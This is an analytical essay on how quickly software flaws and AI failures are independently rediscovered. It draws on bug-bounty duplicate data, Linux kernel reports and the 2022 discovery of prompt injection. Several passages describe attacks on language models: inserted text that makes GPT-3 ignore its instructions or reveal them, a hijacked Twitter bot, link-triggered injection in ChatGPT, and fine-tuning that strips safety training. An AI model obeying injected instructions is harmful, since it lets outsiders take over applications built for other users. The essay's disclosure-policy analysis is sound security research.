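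Hints from the first finder are a more serious problem. The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in January 2018, are a good example. They let a program read data that the processor should have kept from it, and most of the affected designs had been vulnerable for many years. Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported both flaws to chip makers in June 2017. Before the end of that year, teams at Graz University of Technology in Austria and the German company Cyberus Technology had each found Meltdown too, and a group around the cryptographer Paul Kocher had found Spectre.

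Some of the four finders had seen the same hints, so four discoveries in about six months are weaker evidence that the flaws were about to surface than they seem. In July 2017 the researcher Anders Fogh published a blog post on his unsuccessful attempt to read protected memory in this way. The Graz team knew Fogh, and in its paper on Meltdown it said that conversations with him in 2016 had led to the discovery. Fogh's ideas did not come from Horn, so they were a public trigger, like the release of Llama 2.

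Another hint probably did come from Horn. Greenberg (2018) reported in the Wired article *Triple Meltdown* that the Graz researchers had noticed large companies taking an unusual interest in a defence the researchers had designed against a lesser problem. This interest made the researchers suspect a worse flaw. The companies were apparently preparing for the flaw that Horn had reported in confidence. By the definition used here, a find that depended on this clue would not be an independent rediscovery.

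If the Graz and Cyberus teams both found Meltdown independently, there were two rediscoveries in about six months, which suggests an average wait of three months. If neither did, six months without a rediscovery gives only a lower limit of about two months on the average wait, which could be many years.

Whether to exclude such finds also depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how hard a failure is to find should leave them out. But someone deciding whether to publish after warning the developer may want to include them, because the warning can produce hints even if nobody publishes anything.

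When a paper calls other work "concurrent", that is weak evidence of independent discovery. The November 2023 paper *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (RLHF is a common form of safety training) calls the studies by Yang's and Qi's groups concurrent, although both had been public for about a month. It then says that their results raise the question of whether fine-tuning can also remove protections from more advanced models, and sets out to answer it. Its authors may well have started earlier and written the introduction later, but the paper reads more like a follow-up than an independent discovery.

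Lermen and colleagues posted their paper less than four weeks after Yang's, and they cite both earlier studies only as related work. They may also have begun before either study appeared, especially since they applied the idea to a much larger model. So a search for the word "concurrent" would miss this possible case, and it would include a doubtful one.

The field's conventions encourage this loose use of "concurrent". NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has told authors that papers which appeared less than two months before its submission deadline generally count as concurrent. The rule is fair for assigning credit, because nobody can keep up with every recent paper. But a group could read a paper six weeks before the deadline, reproduce its result, and still have its work count as concurrent.

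### A four-month window

Even a single publication gives some information about the discovery rate, whether or not a rival appears. Suppose every group needs four months to turn a finding into a paper. A rival who found the failure more than four months before publication would have published first, and one who had not found it by publication would read about it instead. Observers can therefore use concurrent work to see who else found the failure in the four months before each publication.

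If no rival appears in four months and the discovery rate is constant, the average wait is above about 1.3 months with 95% confidence, by the same rule as for the DNS flaw (four months divided by three). The apparent lack of a rival for Qi's finding about harmless training data is therefore compatible with an average wait of six weeks or 50 years.

Finding a rival is more informative than finding none, but it still gives only a rough estimate of the average wait. With one rival in one window, the best estimate is four months, and the 95% interval runs from about three weeks to 13 years. The March 2024 pair leaves little doubt that someone else had found that failure, but one pair is too little data to establish whether such finds usually take months or years.

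The windows are more useful when added together. Suppose a researcher takes 30 published failures, whose windows total 120 months, and finds three rivals. The average wait is then about 40 months, with a 95% interval from about 14 months to 16 years. If the researcher had found no rivals, the average wait would be above 40 months with 95% confidence.

These figures assume that all 30 failures have the same discovery rate, which is unlikely. We would also expect three rivals if three of the failures had an average wait of four months and nobody would ever have found the other 27. In that case, none of the failures would have an average wait near 40 months. The average is useful for a policy that covers many failures, such as how long developers should normally have for repairs. For any one failure, it is only a starting point, to be raised or lowered according to how many people were working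 on similar things.

The length of the window is also uncertain. It depends on how long the rivals take to get from discovery to paper, not how long the first finder takes. Carlini's group took about five months from its realisation to its paper, mostly to give the companies time to respond. Finlayson's group took at least three and a half weeks from the end of its data collection to its paper, plus an unknown time before that. If rivals typically need two months instead of four, the three rivals come from only 60 months of observation, and the estimate falls to 20 months.

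### Missing rivals and missing singletons

Some groups abandon a project when they see that someone else has published the same result. Their discoveries never appear as concurrent work, so counting only published rivals underestimates the discovery rate.

*Scooped!* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured how often concurrent work happens in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. It used the Protein Data Bank, an archive in which researchers must normally deposit a structure before a journal will publish it. The archive dates each deposit and can keep the contents confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore identify pairs of teams that had each deposited the same structure before either had published, and see what happened to the team that came second.

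Most of the scooped teams published anyway. They were only about 2.5% less likely to publish than the teams that beat them, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations. If AI researchers behave the same way, few groups with a finished result will fail to publish it, so a count of rivals based on published papers needs only a small correction.

That reassurance applies only to projects as far along as those in the study. By the time a team deposits a structure, it has done nearly all the work and has little to lose by writing it up. But a team that has spent two weeks on an odd answer from a model may stop when a rival's paper appears, and it has no reason to tell anyone. AI research also has no archive that records findings in confidence before publication, although private reports to developers sometimes serve a similar purpose. Companies' internal testers, and people who mean to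 misuse a failure, may never have intended to publish.

There is also the opposite bias, which affects the historical lists of multiple discoveries too. People notice two papers on the same failure in the same week, but not the paper that had no rival. The table shows how much these problems could change the estimate from the invented sample of 30 failures.

| Assumption | Rivals | Months observed | Estimated average wait |
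|---|---|---|---|
| All three rivals are independent, and there were no others | 3 | 120 | 40 months |
| One of the three had a hint from the first finder | 2 | 120 | 60 months |
| Three more rivals existed but never published | 6 | 120 | 20 months |
| Rivals need two months to write a paper, not four | 3 | 60 | 20 months |
| The researcher leaves out the 27 failures without a rival | 3 | 12 | 4 months |

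The last mistake is by far the largest, and it is easy to make. Averaging over the March 2024 pair, the October 2023 papers, the reversal curse and emergent misalignment would be an example, because those cases are well known partly for having more than one finder. A fair count would start from a list compiled without regard to how many people found each failure, such as every failure reported at one conference in a given year. The researcher would then search for concurrent work on each, ask the authors whether they knew of anyone who had dropped a similar project, and keep in the count the failures for which nothing turned up.

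## What duplicate private reports of software bugs show

Software companies keep records that allow a fair count of independent rediscoveries. When someone privately reports a flaw in a browser or an operating system, the company logs the report with its date and normally keeps it confidential until a fix is ready. Other people cannot see the report during that time, so a duplicate that arrives then is usually an independent rediscovery with a known date. The records also include flaws that only one person reported, which are missing from the historical collections of multiple discoveries.

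*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes a flaw in the Chrome browser that an outside tester known as SkyLined reported on 3 February 2011 and someone at Microsoft reported on 14 February. If SkyLined had published the flaw at once, nobody would have known that a rediscovery was 11 days away.

Reporters also have little reason to wait. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) note in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* that companies typically pay nothing for a duplicate. So someone who finds a flaw does best to report it at once, without knowing whether a rival already has.

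### What the studies counted

Much of the interest in these records comes from a dispute over whether governments should keep software flaws secret for spying or tell the companies that make the software. Secrecy is less risky for the public if nobody else is likely to find the flaw.

Andy Ozment made an early count in 2005, using Microsoft security bulletins that credited more than one finder. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner looked at Chrome in 2013 as a small part of a study of bug bounties. Herr and colleagues published two versions of their study in 2017, and Schneier (2017) posted the abstract of the first in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed the records of a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws) in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Atefi and colleagues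 later studied Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind most of Chrome's code.

| Study | Flaws | What counts as rediscovery | Time window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | The bulletin credits more than one finder | First report to repair | 7.69% |
| Finifter and others | Chrome | More than one party found the flaw | No fixed period | 4.6% according to Herr and colleagues; Ablon and Bogart give 2.25–5% |
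| Herr and colleagues, first version | More than 4,300, in several products | The records mark the report as a duplicate | One year | 15–20% |
| Herr and colleagues, revised version | 2,679, nearly all of high or critical severity | Two different parties reported the flaw | First report to repair | 12.7% overall; Chrome 10.8%, Android 21.9%, Firefox 14.0%, OpenSSL 3.5% |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 exploits from one private group, 2002–2016 | An outsider found the flaw and made it public | 90 days, one year and 14 years | 0.87%, 5.76% and about 40%; mean life 6.9 years |
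| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium 2008–2022, Firefox 2012–2022 | Two different people reported the flaw | First report to repair | Finished releases: 8.63% and 9.27%; test releases: 4.26% and 12.37% |

Nearly all these results give the share of flaws that others rediscovered, not how quickly they did so. When others rediscover 10% of a company's flaws before it repairs them, they are finding flaws quickly if repairs take a week and slowly if repairs take a year.

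### Why Herr's figures fell

Herr and colleagues at first relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chromium's bug database. Google tests Chrome with a system called ClusterFuzz, which feeds the browser junk data until it crashes and then files its own reports. Some of the labelled duplicates were ClusterFuzz reporting the same flaw twice, and others were repeat reports from one person, so neither kind involved a second finder.

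For the revised version, the researchers checked the Chromium duplicates by hand and counted a flaw only if two different parties, one of which could be Google, had reported it. The shares for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points. The researchers also excluded doubtful duplicates. One Chrome flaw had two duplicates from different people, but they counted neither because one concerned other software and nobody could reproduce the other.

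They also dropped a calculation based on an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency holds. In the first version, they had suggested that rediscovery of secret government flaws might account for up to a third of the unrepaired flaws that attackers were caught using each year. In the revision, they conceded that no public research had shown what the government's flaws are like.

### Rediscovery within a month of "disclosure"

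Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries on Chrome and Android came within a month of the original flaw's "disclosure". They used "disclosure" to mean the first private report to the company, so the people who rediscovered these flaws had no published description. If they had meant publication, as the word ordinarily suggests, the finds in that month would mostly have been replications.

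The 60% refers only to flaws that somebody rediscovered. For Chrome, 6.9% of all flaws had a duplicate within a month and 10.2% had one within a year. About two-thirds of the year's rediscoveries therefore came in the first month, but 93% of flaws had no duplicate by then.

The Android figure is less precise because the researchers knew only the month of each report. Of the 77 rediscovered flaws, 20 had a duplicate in the same calendar month as the first report. The share exceeds 60% only if one includes the following month, and a duplicate from late in that month could come almost two months after the first report. In the first version, the researchers gave the same 13.9% of Android flaws as a 60-day figure.

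Rediscoveries would seem to cluster early even if the discovery rate were constant, because duplicates are no longer counted once the company repairs the flaw. Atefi and colleagues report that developers repaired about 20% of flaws within five days. Few flaws are still open after six months, so few can receive a duplicate report that late.

To correct for this, Atefi and colleagues estimated the discovery rate by dividing each day's rediscoveries by the number of flaws still unrepaired. This estimate still fell quickly in the first days, then stayed at a low, steady level for a long time.

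A mixture of easy and hard flaws would produce this pattern even if the rate of rediscovery for each flaw never changed. Suppose that one flaw in ten is easy and takes others a month on average to find, while each of the rest takes ten years on average. Others would then rediscover about 7% of the flaws in the first month, 3% of the remaining ones in the second, and under 1% a month by the sixth. If a flaw has no duplicate after three months, the chance that it is easy has fallen from 10% to 0.6%.

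For a researcher who has reported a failure and is waiting for a repair, the first few weeks are therefore the most informative. If nobody else has reported the failure by then, the chance that someone will do so in the next week is probably lower than it was at the start.

### Adjusting for the time to repair

Chromium's developers release test versions, which mainly testers use, before the finished ones. Others rediscovered 8.63% of the flaws in finished versions and 4.26% of those in test versions. Developers repaired the flaws in test versions much sooner, which left less time to rediscover them, so the lower share does not by itself show that they were harder to find. The last column of the table below divides each share by the average time to repair.

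| Software | Outside reporters | Share rediscovered | Average time to repair | Rediscoveries per 100 flaws in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, finished versions | 1,297 | 8.63% | 81 days | 3.2 |
| Chromium, test versions | 198 | 4.26% | 12 days | 10.3 |
| Firefox, finished versions | 413 | 9.27% | 74 days | 3.8 |
| Firefox, test versions | 285 | 12.37% | 103 days | 3.6 |

With this adjustment, others rediscovered flaws in Chromium's test versions about three times as fast, although far fewer outsiders were reporting them. For Firefox, the difference between the two kinds of release almost disappeared.

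The adjustment exaggerates the difference for Chromium, because a 12-day window covers only the early period when rediscovery is fastest. But when Atefi and colleagues compared flaws in the same week after the first report, they still found higher rediscovery rates in test versions. They concluded that testers find many of the easy flaws before a version is finished, so the flaws that remain are harder to find.

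If 3.2 of every 100 flaws are rediscovered in 30 days and that rate stays constant, the average wait for a rediscovery is about two and a half years. The rate falls over time, so the average is probably longer. The average can be this long even when many rediscoveries happen in the first week, because those involve a few flaws that are easy to find.

### Which flaws, and who was looking

Herr and colleagues counted mostly serious flaws, and studies disagree about whether people rediscover serious flaws more or less often than others. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told them that 16.9% of the most severe flaws reported through its service had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the second tier and 25.8% in the third. Atefi and colleagues, however, found that critical flaws had the highest share of rediscoveries in Chromium. They suggested that this was partly because companies pay more for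 severe flaws, which can attract enough people to make up for the difficulty of finding them.

How often bugs are rediscovered depends heavily on how many people are looking. Herr and colleagues found no rediscoveries among the Chrome flaws of 2009, the first full year after the browser's release, and thought this might be because few people were examining it. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a study which found that more people took part in bug bounties during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the number of valid duplicate reports rose disproportionately.

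This is what one would expect if people search separately. Suppose each flaw in the earlier Poisson model has an expected 0.1 finders, and the number of searchers then doubles. The number of flaws with at least one finder rises by a factor of 1.9, while the number with at least two rises by a factor of 3.7. A higher share of duplicates can therefore mean that more people are looking, even if the flaws are no easier to find.

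Record-keeping also affects the figures. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for years. OpenSSL's list credits only one of them. Herr and colleagues found just two duplicates among 57 OpenSSL flaws, and they warned that the project's records were inconsistent. A person connected with OpenSSL also told them that open-source projects may repair a flaw within seven days, which leaves little time for a second report.

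Duplicate reports can also overstate independent rediscovery. Some people submit the same flaw under several names in the hope of more money, and companies may merge reports of similar but distinct flaws.

### Why RAND's rates look so much lower

Ablon and Bogart studied how often outsiders publicly disclosed flaws that a private group had found and kept secret. The group's position is closer to that of someone who finds a failure and says nothing. It could keep the flaws secret for years, so the researchers could observe much longer waits than in a company's queue. They estimated that the flaws had a mean life of 6.9 years, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years.

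Herr and colleagues doubted that outsiders rediscover so few flaws, and they especially doubted the figure of under 1% within 90 days. They objected that only 127 of the 207 exploits had the necessary dates, about nine for each year of data, and that others could not check the records because RAND had not released them. They also questioned how well one group's collection represents what governments hold.

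Ablon and Bogart suggested that private groups and public bug hunters may look for different flaws and use different methods. Automated testing with junk input, for example, often finds different flaws than careful reading of the code does. If the two groups do differ in this way, the public really would rediscover the private group's flaws at a lower rate than flaws found by bug hunters.

Part of the disagreement, however, comes from how Ablon and Bogart summarised their data. They calculated the share of exploits that became public in each year and reported the median, 5.76%, although the share varied widely from year to year. The total for each year also included exploits whose status was unknown. The mean life of 6.9 years comes from the 127 exploits that had known dates and were clearly either public or still secret. If exploits become public at a constant rate, this mean life implies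 that 1 − exp(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%, do so within a year. That figure is well within the range Herr and colleagues found, but it may be somewhat too high, since exploits of unknown status may more often have stayed secret.

The same problem affects the 90-day figure more. Many short periods pass without any flaw becoming public, which lowers the median. The median for 30-day periods was zero, but that does not mean that no flaw ever became public within a month. A mean life of 6.9 years implies that about 3.5% of flaws would become public within 90 days, four times the reported 0.87%.

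After three months, others had rediscovered 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, still roughly three to six times the 3.5% figure. The differences in the flaws and in who searched for them could explain this gap.

The long-run figure of 40% understates the share of flaws that become public within 14 years of discovery. It is the share of the whole collection that had become public by 2016, and the group had found some of the flaws only a year or two earlier, so those had little time to become public. A mean life of 6.9 years implies a 14-year share of about 87%.

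### Finders who say nothing

Neither kind of record shows when someone rediscovered a flaw and kept it secret. If a foreign intelligence service found one of the RAND group's flaws in 2010 and told nobody, Ablon and Bogart would still have counted it as unknown to outsiders. Their 6.9 years is the average time until a flaw becomes public, and the average time until anyone else finds it could be much shorter.

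Companies' bug report queues record only people who choose to report. Attackers generally don't, and they look for different flaws than bug hunters do. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws that attackers had used. All 37 affected stable releases, compared with 78.9% of the flaws that outsiders reported. The sample is small, and attackers have little reason to study test versions that few people use, but the difference shows that the number of bug hunters who find a flaw is an imperfect guide to how soon an attacker would find it.

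### The Linux duplicates of 2026

All these data end in 2022 or earlier, before AI tools could find software flaws in large numbers. The Linux kernel shows how quickly the discovery rate can change. Its developers receive reports of security flaws through a private mailing list.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, the kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau said in March 2026 that the list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. That is about 12 to 35 times as many. Most of the new reports described real flaws.

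In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". SoylentNews quotes him blaming "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Maintainers were spending their time telling reporters that somebody had fixed the flaw a week or a month before.

The developers' instructions reflect this experience. An older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* allowed reporters to treat a flaw as public if they found it with a widely available scanning tool that anyone could run again. The newer documentation requires reporters to treat any flaw found with the help of AI as public, because such flaws "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Reporters may say that they have a working demonstration but should not post it.

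These observations come from people who handle the reports, and they are not a count like Herr's. Some of the duplicates arrived after the developers had published a fix. Their senders may have found the flaw independently in an older copy of the code, but they could also have learned of it from the fix, and Herr and colleagues would not have counted these reports.

Even so, the developers' statement is strong evidence of fast rediscovery for one class of flaws. Few people are better placed to notice duplicates, and the developers have no obvious reason to exaggerate how quickly outsiders find flaws in their software. They also changed their procedure because of the duplicates. If a flaw had even a 20% chance of being found again within a day, and the rate were constant, the average wait for rediscovery would be four and a half days, compared with years for the browser flaws.

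### Finders who share a tool

Two people who run the same AI tool on the same code are more likely to find the same flaw than two people who each read the code in their own way, so their finds are not statistically independent. They still count as independent rediscovery, as defined at the start, if the second finder had no information from the first.

Herr and colleagues took the same view in 2017. They counted a flaw as rediscovered even when both parties had used the same testing software, and argued that malicious people are more likely to have a tool that is widely available. This is reasonable if the question is whether someone else would have found the flaw.

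The correlation does change what one can infer about other flaws. Suppose that an AI tool has a 90% chance per run of finding each of the easiest 10% of flaws in a program, and a 0.1% chance of finding each of the rest. Averaged over all the flaws, the chance that a run finds a given flaw is about 9%. Compare 20 people who each run this tool once with 20 people who each have a 9% chance of finding any given flaw, whether it is easy or hard.

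| | 20 unrelated searches | 20 runs of the same tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all flaws that someone finds | 85% | 12% |
| Chance that a second search finds a flaw that the first one found | 9% | 89% |

The people with the same tool nearly always find the same flaws, but together they miss 88% of the flaws in the program. Their duplicate reports show only that others would quickly find flaws the tool can detect. A flaw that someone discovered by an unusual method could remain hidden from everyone else for years.

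Ten duplicate reports found with the same tool are much weaker evidence that a flaw is easy to find than ten from people who worked in different ways. After the second or third, each further duplicate from the tool mostly confirms that the tool can find the flaw, and adds little evidence about how hard the flaw would be to find without it.

Knowing how the first finder discovered a flaw therefore helps in estimating how soon others would find it. If the finder used a public AI tool and a simple prompt, others would probably find it within days, judging by the Linux experience. If the finder had a tool that others lack, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, the wait depends partly on when others get a comparable tool.

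A shared tool can also make the discovery rate jump. A flaw may sit in the kernel for 15 years with almost no chance of anyone finding it, and then several people find it the week a better model comes out.

### Why a duplicate is better evidence than a replication

Like concurrent work, a duplicate private report comes from someone who had no description of the bug to follow. It is also dated, so a duplicate that arrives soon after the first report can be strong evidence of fast rediscovery.

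Suppose that others would take either one month or ten years on average to find a flaw, with both equally likely beforehand, and that everyone who finds it reports it. The chance of a duplicate report within the first month is 63% if the average is one month and 0.8% if it is ten years. If a duplicate arrives in that month, the chance that rediscovery is fast rises from 50% to about 99%. If none arrives, it falls to 27%. In the earlier example, replication within a week raised the chance only from 50% to 54%.

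Some finders don't report the bugs they find, so the absence of duplicates is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. If both finders used the same tools, a duplicate report is not much weaker as evidence, as long as other people will keep using those tools on the same code.

Companies and developers may soon have fewer such records. Oyama and colleagues report that bug-bounty platforms and the programmes they host have responded to low-quality AI reports with measures such as deposits, limits on how many reports newcomers can send and demands for a working demonstration. These rules discourage some people from reporting the bugs they find but do not affect attackers, who never use the platforms.

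The Linux developers' new rule will also reduce the number of duplicates. When people report AI-found flaws publicly, some of those who would have found the same flaw the next day will read about it first. Torvalds complained that private reporting makes duplication worse because reporters cannot see each other's reports, but this secrecy also makes a duplicate good evidence of independent rediscovery.

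## What private reports of AI failures show

A dated private report of an AI failure shows that someone found it before it became public. One such report places the first known discovery of prompt injection 131 days before Riley Goodside published his examples, which others replicated in about a day. Treating those 131 days as the time to independent rediscovery relies on one company's account of its own e-mails and assumes that Goodside had not learned of the company's work.

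### The prompt injection case in 2022

In early May 2022, staff at Preamble, a company that sells security products for AI, were testing OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They found that a sentence inserted into the text GPT-3 was supposed to classify could make it ignore its instructions and give a wrong label. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company e-mailed OpenAI at 4:11 p.m. on 3 May, and OpenAI confirmed receipt half an hour later. Preamble sent more examples the next day.

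Preamble's chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, later wrote in *5 Years of Defending AI* (Preamble, 2026) that the company decided not to share its methods publicly because the attack was so simple and effective. The company also applied for patents on defences.

In early September the company's staff described the attack in a preprint, a paper posted before peer review. *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of 40 handwritten examples on GPT-3 and three smaller models. Seven of the eight authors worked at Preamble.

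Goodside's examples followed six days later and used translation instead of classification. Willison named the attack the next day and also published a variation that made the model reveal its instructions, so replication took about a day. Three days after that, people used the attack against the Twitter account that promoted remote jobs. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reports that hundreds of people tried it before the account shut down. Preamble released its description of the May report a week later.

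### Checking the dates

Preamble gains from an early date, since it advertises itself as the discoverer of prompt injection and has sought patents. No independent source confirms the May report. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, also dates the report to May, but cites Preamble's own account. Branch and colleagues mentioned in the preprint, without giving a date, that they had sent OpenAI a report, which shows that Preamble was claiming to have reported the problem before Goodside posted anything.

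The May date is still probably right. Preamble has published images of the e-mails, and OpenAI, which should have the originals, could easily contradict a false date. The patent office's filing date would be a further check.

Goodside's first post went up at about 1 a.m. Greenwich Mean Time on 12 September. That time comes from the identifier of the tweet in Selvi's link, since Twitter builds the time of posting into each tweet's identifier. It was still the evening of 11 September in America, so the date Willison's post implies (the 11th) and the date The Decoder shows on the tweet (the 12th) are both correct.

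The attack on the Twitter account is the best documented event. The Decoder shows tweets from 15 September, and the AI Incident Database's *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* gives the same date.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Days since the private report | Evidence for the date from outside Preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Preamble reports the attack to OpenAI | 0 | None that is independent |
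| 5 September | Branch and colleagues submit their preprint | 125 | The preprint server's time stamp |
| 11 September | Goodside posts his examples | 131 | Willison; the tweet's identifier |
| 12 September | Willison names the attack and varies it | 132 | The date on his post |
| 15 September | Twitter users take over the remote-jobs account | 135 | Willison, The Decoder, AI Incident Database |
| 22 September | Preamble releases its account | 142 | None for the day; Selvi cited the account on 5 December |

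### Did Goodside know?

Goodside could have learned of the attack from the preprint, or from a rumour that started with the report to OpenAI. The public record neither shows that he did nor rules it out.

Press reports do not settle whether Goodside discovered prompt injection independently of Preamble. The Register's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bot bad manners* (2022) credits Goodside with the discovery and does not mention Preamble. According to Gizmodo, Goodside wrote that he had discovered it. Ars Technica puts the preprint first and credits Goodside with bringing the problem to wide attention. Selvi wrote that the finding stayed private until Goodside released it, which might suggest that Goodside got it from Preamble, but Selvi cites only Preamble's account and Goodside's tweet.

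Goodside more likely than not found the attack independently. He chose a different task from the one in the preprint. The preprint's abstract describes the attack in technical terms, and a reader could easily miss that it was about a model obeying commands hidden in its input. Willison, who was also experimenting with GPT-3, credits a Hacker News user called upwardbound with pointing him to the preprint, and that user's profile identifies a researcher at Preamble. If even Willison heard of the preprint from the company behind it, it probably had not been widely read.

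The similar wording of the two attacks is only weak evidence of copying, because both asked the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which is the obvious way to phrase such an attack. The best evidence would be a statement from Goodside about what he had read, or notes from his earlier experiments, like the data collection dates that helped establish independence for the two March 2024 papers.

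### One attack, two replication lags

The preprint contained everything a reader needed to reproduce the attack. Yet nobody is known to have replicated it in the six days after its submission, unless Goodside's own posts count as a replication. The first replication after his posts appeared in about a day, and hundreds of people had joined in by the end of the week.

The attack was no harder to copy on 6 September than on 12 September, but by the later date many more people had heard of it, through a short example they could understand at a glance. Replication lag therefore depends on the audience and the presentation as well as on the failure. For the same attack, counting from the preprint would give quite a different lag from counting from the tweet.

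### How little 131 days can settle

If Goodside found the attack independently, the case gives a single gap of 131 days. With only that gap, the earlier formula puts the average wait between about five weeks and 14 years.

Doubts about the evidence change the interval considerably:

| Assumption | What follows for the average wait |
|---|---|
| Preamble found the attack by 3 May and Goodside found it independently | Between 5 weeks and 14 years |
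| Same, but counting only from the preprint's confirmed date, 5 September | Between 2 days and 8 months |
| Goodside had learned of the attack from Preamble's work | Above about 6 weeks, with no upper limit |

The second row is too strict, because Branch and colleagues must have found the attack some time before they submitted a paper about it. In the third row, the 125 days between the report and the preprint are a wait in which nobody else came forward. In that case the episode contains no independent rediscovery and no longer gives any reason to think that one was near.

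Someone else may also have found the attack earlier and reported it to OpenAI in June, or used it without telling anyone. The 131 days are therefore closer to the time until someone publishes a failure than to the time until anyone finds it.

### Reports that nobody hears about

People know about Preamble's May report largely because the attack became famous in September. The company released its e-mails 11 days after Goodside's posts, when prompt injection was in the news, and said it did so for the historical record. If nobody had rediscovered the attack, the only public mention of the report might have been one undated sentence in the preprint.

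People who privately report a failure have much less reason to publish the e-mails if nobody else ever finds it. Well-known cases will therefore tend to be ones where someone else quickly found the same failure, even if that rarely happens.

Suppose the average wait before someone rediscovers a failure is 20 years, which is outside the interval just calculated. The chance that a particular failure is rediscovered within 131 days is then 1.8%. But if researchers have privately reported 100 such failures, the chance that at least one is rediscovered in that time is 83%. Whoever reported that one would have a story much like Preamble's, while most of the other reporters would have no rediscovery to describe. With only ten reports, the chance would be 16%. So we can't judge how surprising the prompt injection case is without knowing how many comparable reports developers had received.

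The bias is smaller here than it would be in a collection of stories that people tell only after losing credit to someone else. Preamble's staff had already decided to publish the preprint when Goodside first posted.

### Other private reports

Preamble had to e-mail OpenAI and wait for an answer. People who find failures now have more formal channels, such as the bounty company Bugcrowd, through which OpenAI accepts reports. Security firms also publish timelines of their reports. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* gives 15 April 2025 as the date the firm told OpenAI that a link could make ChatGPT follow an outsider's instructions as soon as the page opened.

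Timelines of privately reported AI failures usually start with the report, because that is when the developer becomes involved. The date of discovery matters more for estimating how quickly others rediscover a failure. If a researcher spends two months preparing a demonstration before contacting the developer, others have already had two months to find the same failure.

Slow repairs can make private reports more informative because they leave more time for someone else to report the same flaw before it is published. Willison, in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, describes an attack on NotebookLM, a Google tool for asking questions about one's own documents. Johann Rehberger found the attack and reported it to Google in December, and Google had not fixed it when he published it. Outsiders know only about Rehberger's report, but if Google kept a record of everyone who reported the attack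 in the meantime, that record would show either when someone else rediscovered it or that nobody else reported it.

Bounty programmes are the most promising source, because they have to decide whether a report is a duplicate before they pay. Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues the share of duplicates among software flaws for their 2017 study, so it evidently keeps such records. A similar figure for AI failures would be more useful than many individual stories if it came with the number of reports and the time each stayed open.

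But a programme may have trouble recognising a valid report. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting an apparent leak of other people's personal and health information from ChatGPT. The report was reopened and validated only later, and it then earned the top priority rating and $2,000. Uzonyi writes of a "Hallucination–Breach Ambiguity Problem", apparently meaning that a private record in a model's answer may be a real leak or made up. If a programme dismisses the first report of a real leak as a hallucination, it may not count the second as a duplicate.

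A developer may also reply that it already knew about a failure. If it found the failure independently, that counts as a rediscovery, just as Herr and colleagues counted Google among the finders of Chrome flaws. Only a dated internal record can establish that the developer did so. Preamble describes OpenAI's reply of 3 May as a confirmation of receipt, which leaves open whether anyone at OpenAI had already seen the attack.

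A vague earlier warning does not show that someone had already discovered a specific failure. McHugh quotes OpenAI's remark from January 2022, when it released models trained to follow instructions, that such models might be easier to misuse if someone instructed them to produce unsafe text. The remark concerns people asking a model for harmful material, although in hindsight it can look like knowledge of prompt injection. Goodside's examples of prompt injection showed how a stranger's text could take over an application that somebody else had built.

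### When two AI failures are the same

Two software reports usually describe the same flaw if they lead to the same lines of code and one repair fixes both. AI failures often have no specific lines of code to repair. Glyph, a researcher quoted by Ars Technica, pointed out that older injection attacks exploit syntax errors that programmers can correct, whereas prompt injection involves no error of that kind.

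Whether Preamble and Goodside found the same failure therefore depends on how it is defined. Both found that text inserted into a model's input can override its instructions. A narrower definition would require the text to make the model reveal hidden instructions. Neither of the two early tests that McHugh describes did this, as one made GPT-3 write a hateful story and the other made it mislabel a sentence. The relevant find would then be Willison's of 12 September, but Willison had seen Goodside's posts, so there would be no 131-day gap between independent finds.

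Names don't help much in matching reports of the same attack. Preamble called it "command injection", Branch and colleagues wrote about "adversarial examples", and Willison didn't coin "prompt injection" until September. A search of a developer's inbox for "prompt injection" would have missed Preamble's May report.

It is also unclear which models have the failure. McHugh argues that training models to follow instructions made prompt injection possible, but Branch and colleagues reported that it also worked on three models without that training. Their inserted sentences changed one model's answers in 42.5% of cases and the other two models' answers in 67.5%. These models may have only reacted to the different words, rather than obeyed them. People could have found the failure in older models years before if any changed answer counts, but may have had just a few months if the model must obey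 the inserted sentence.

Even on a single model, the same attack does not always work. Selvi tried six similar wordings on GPT-3. Four redirected the model, and it translated the other two. He also advised trying a failed input again, because it might succeed later. A developer who tests each report once could easily reject a true duplicate, or treat two wordings of one failure as separate discoveries.

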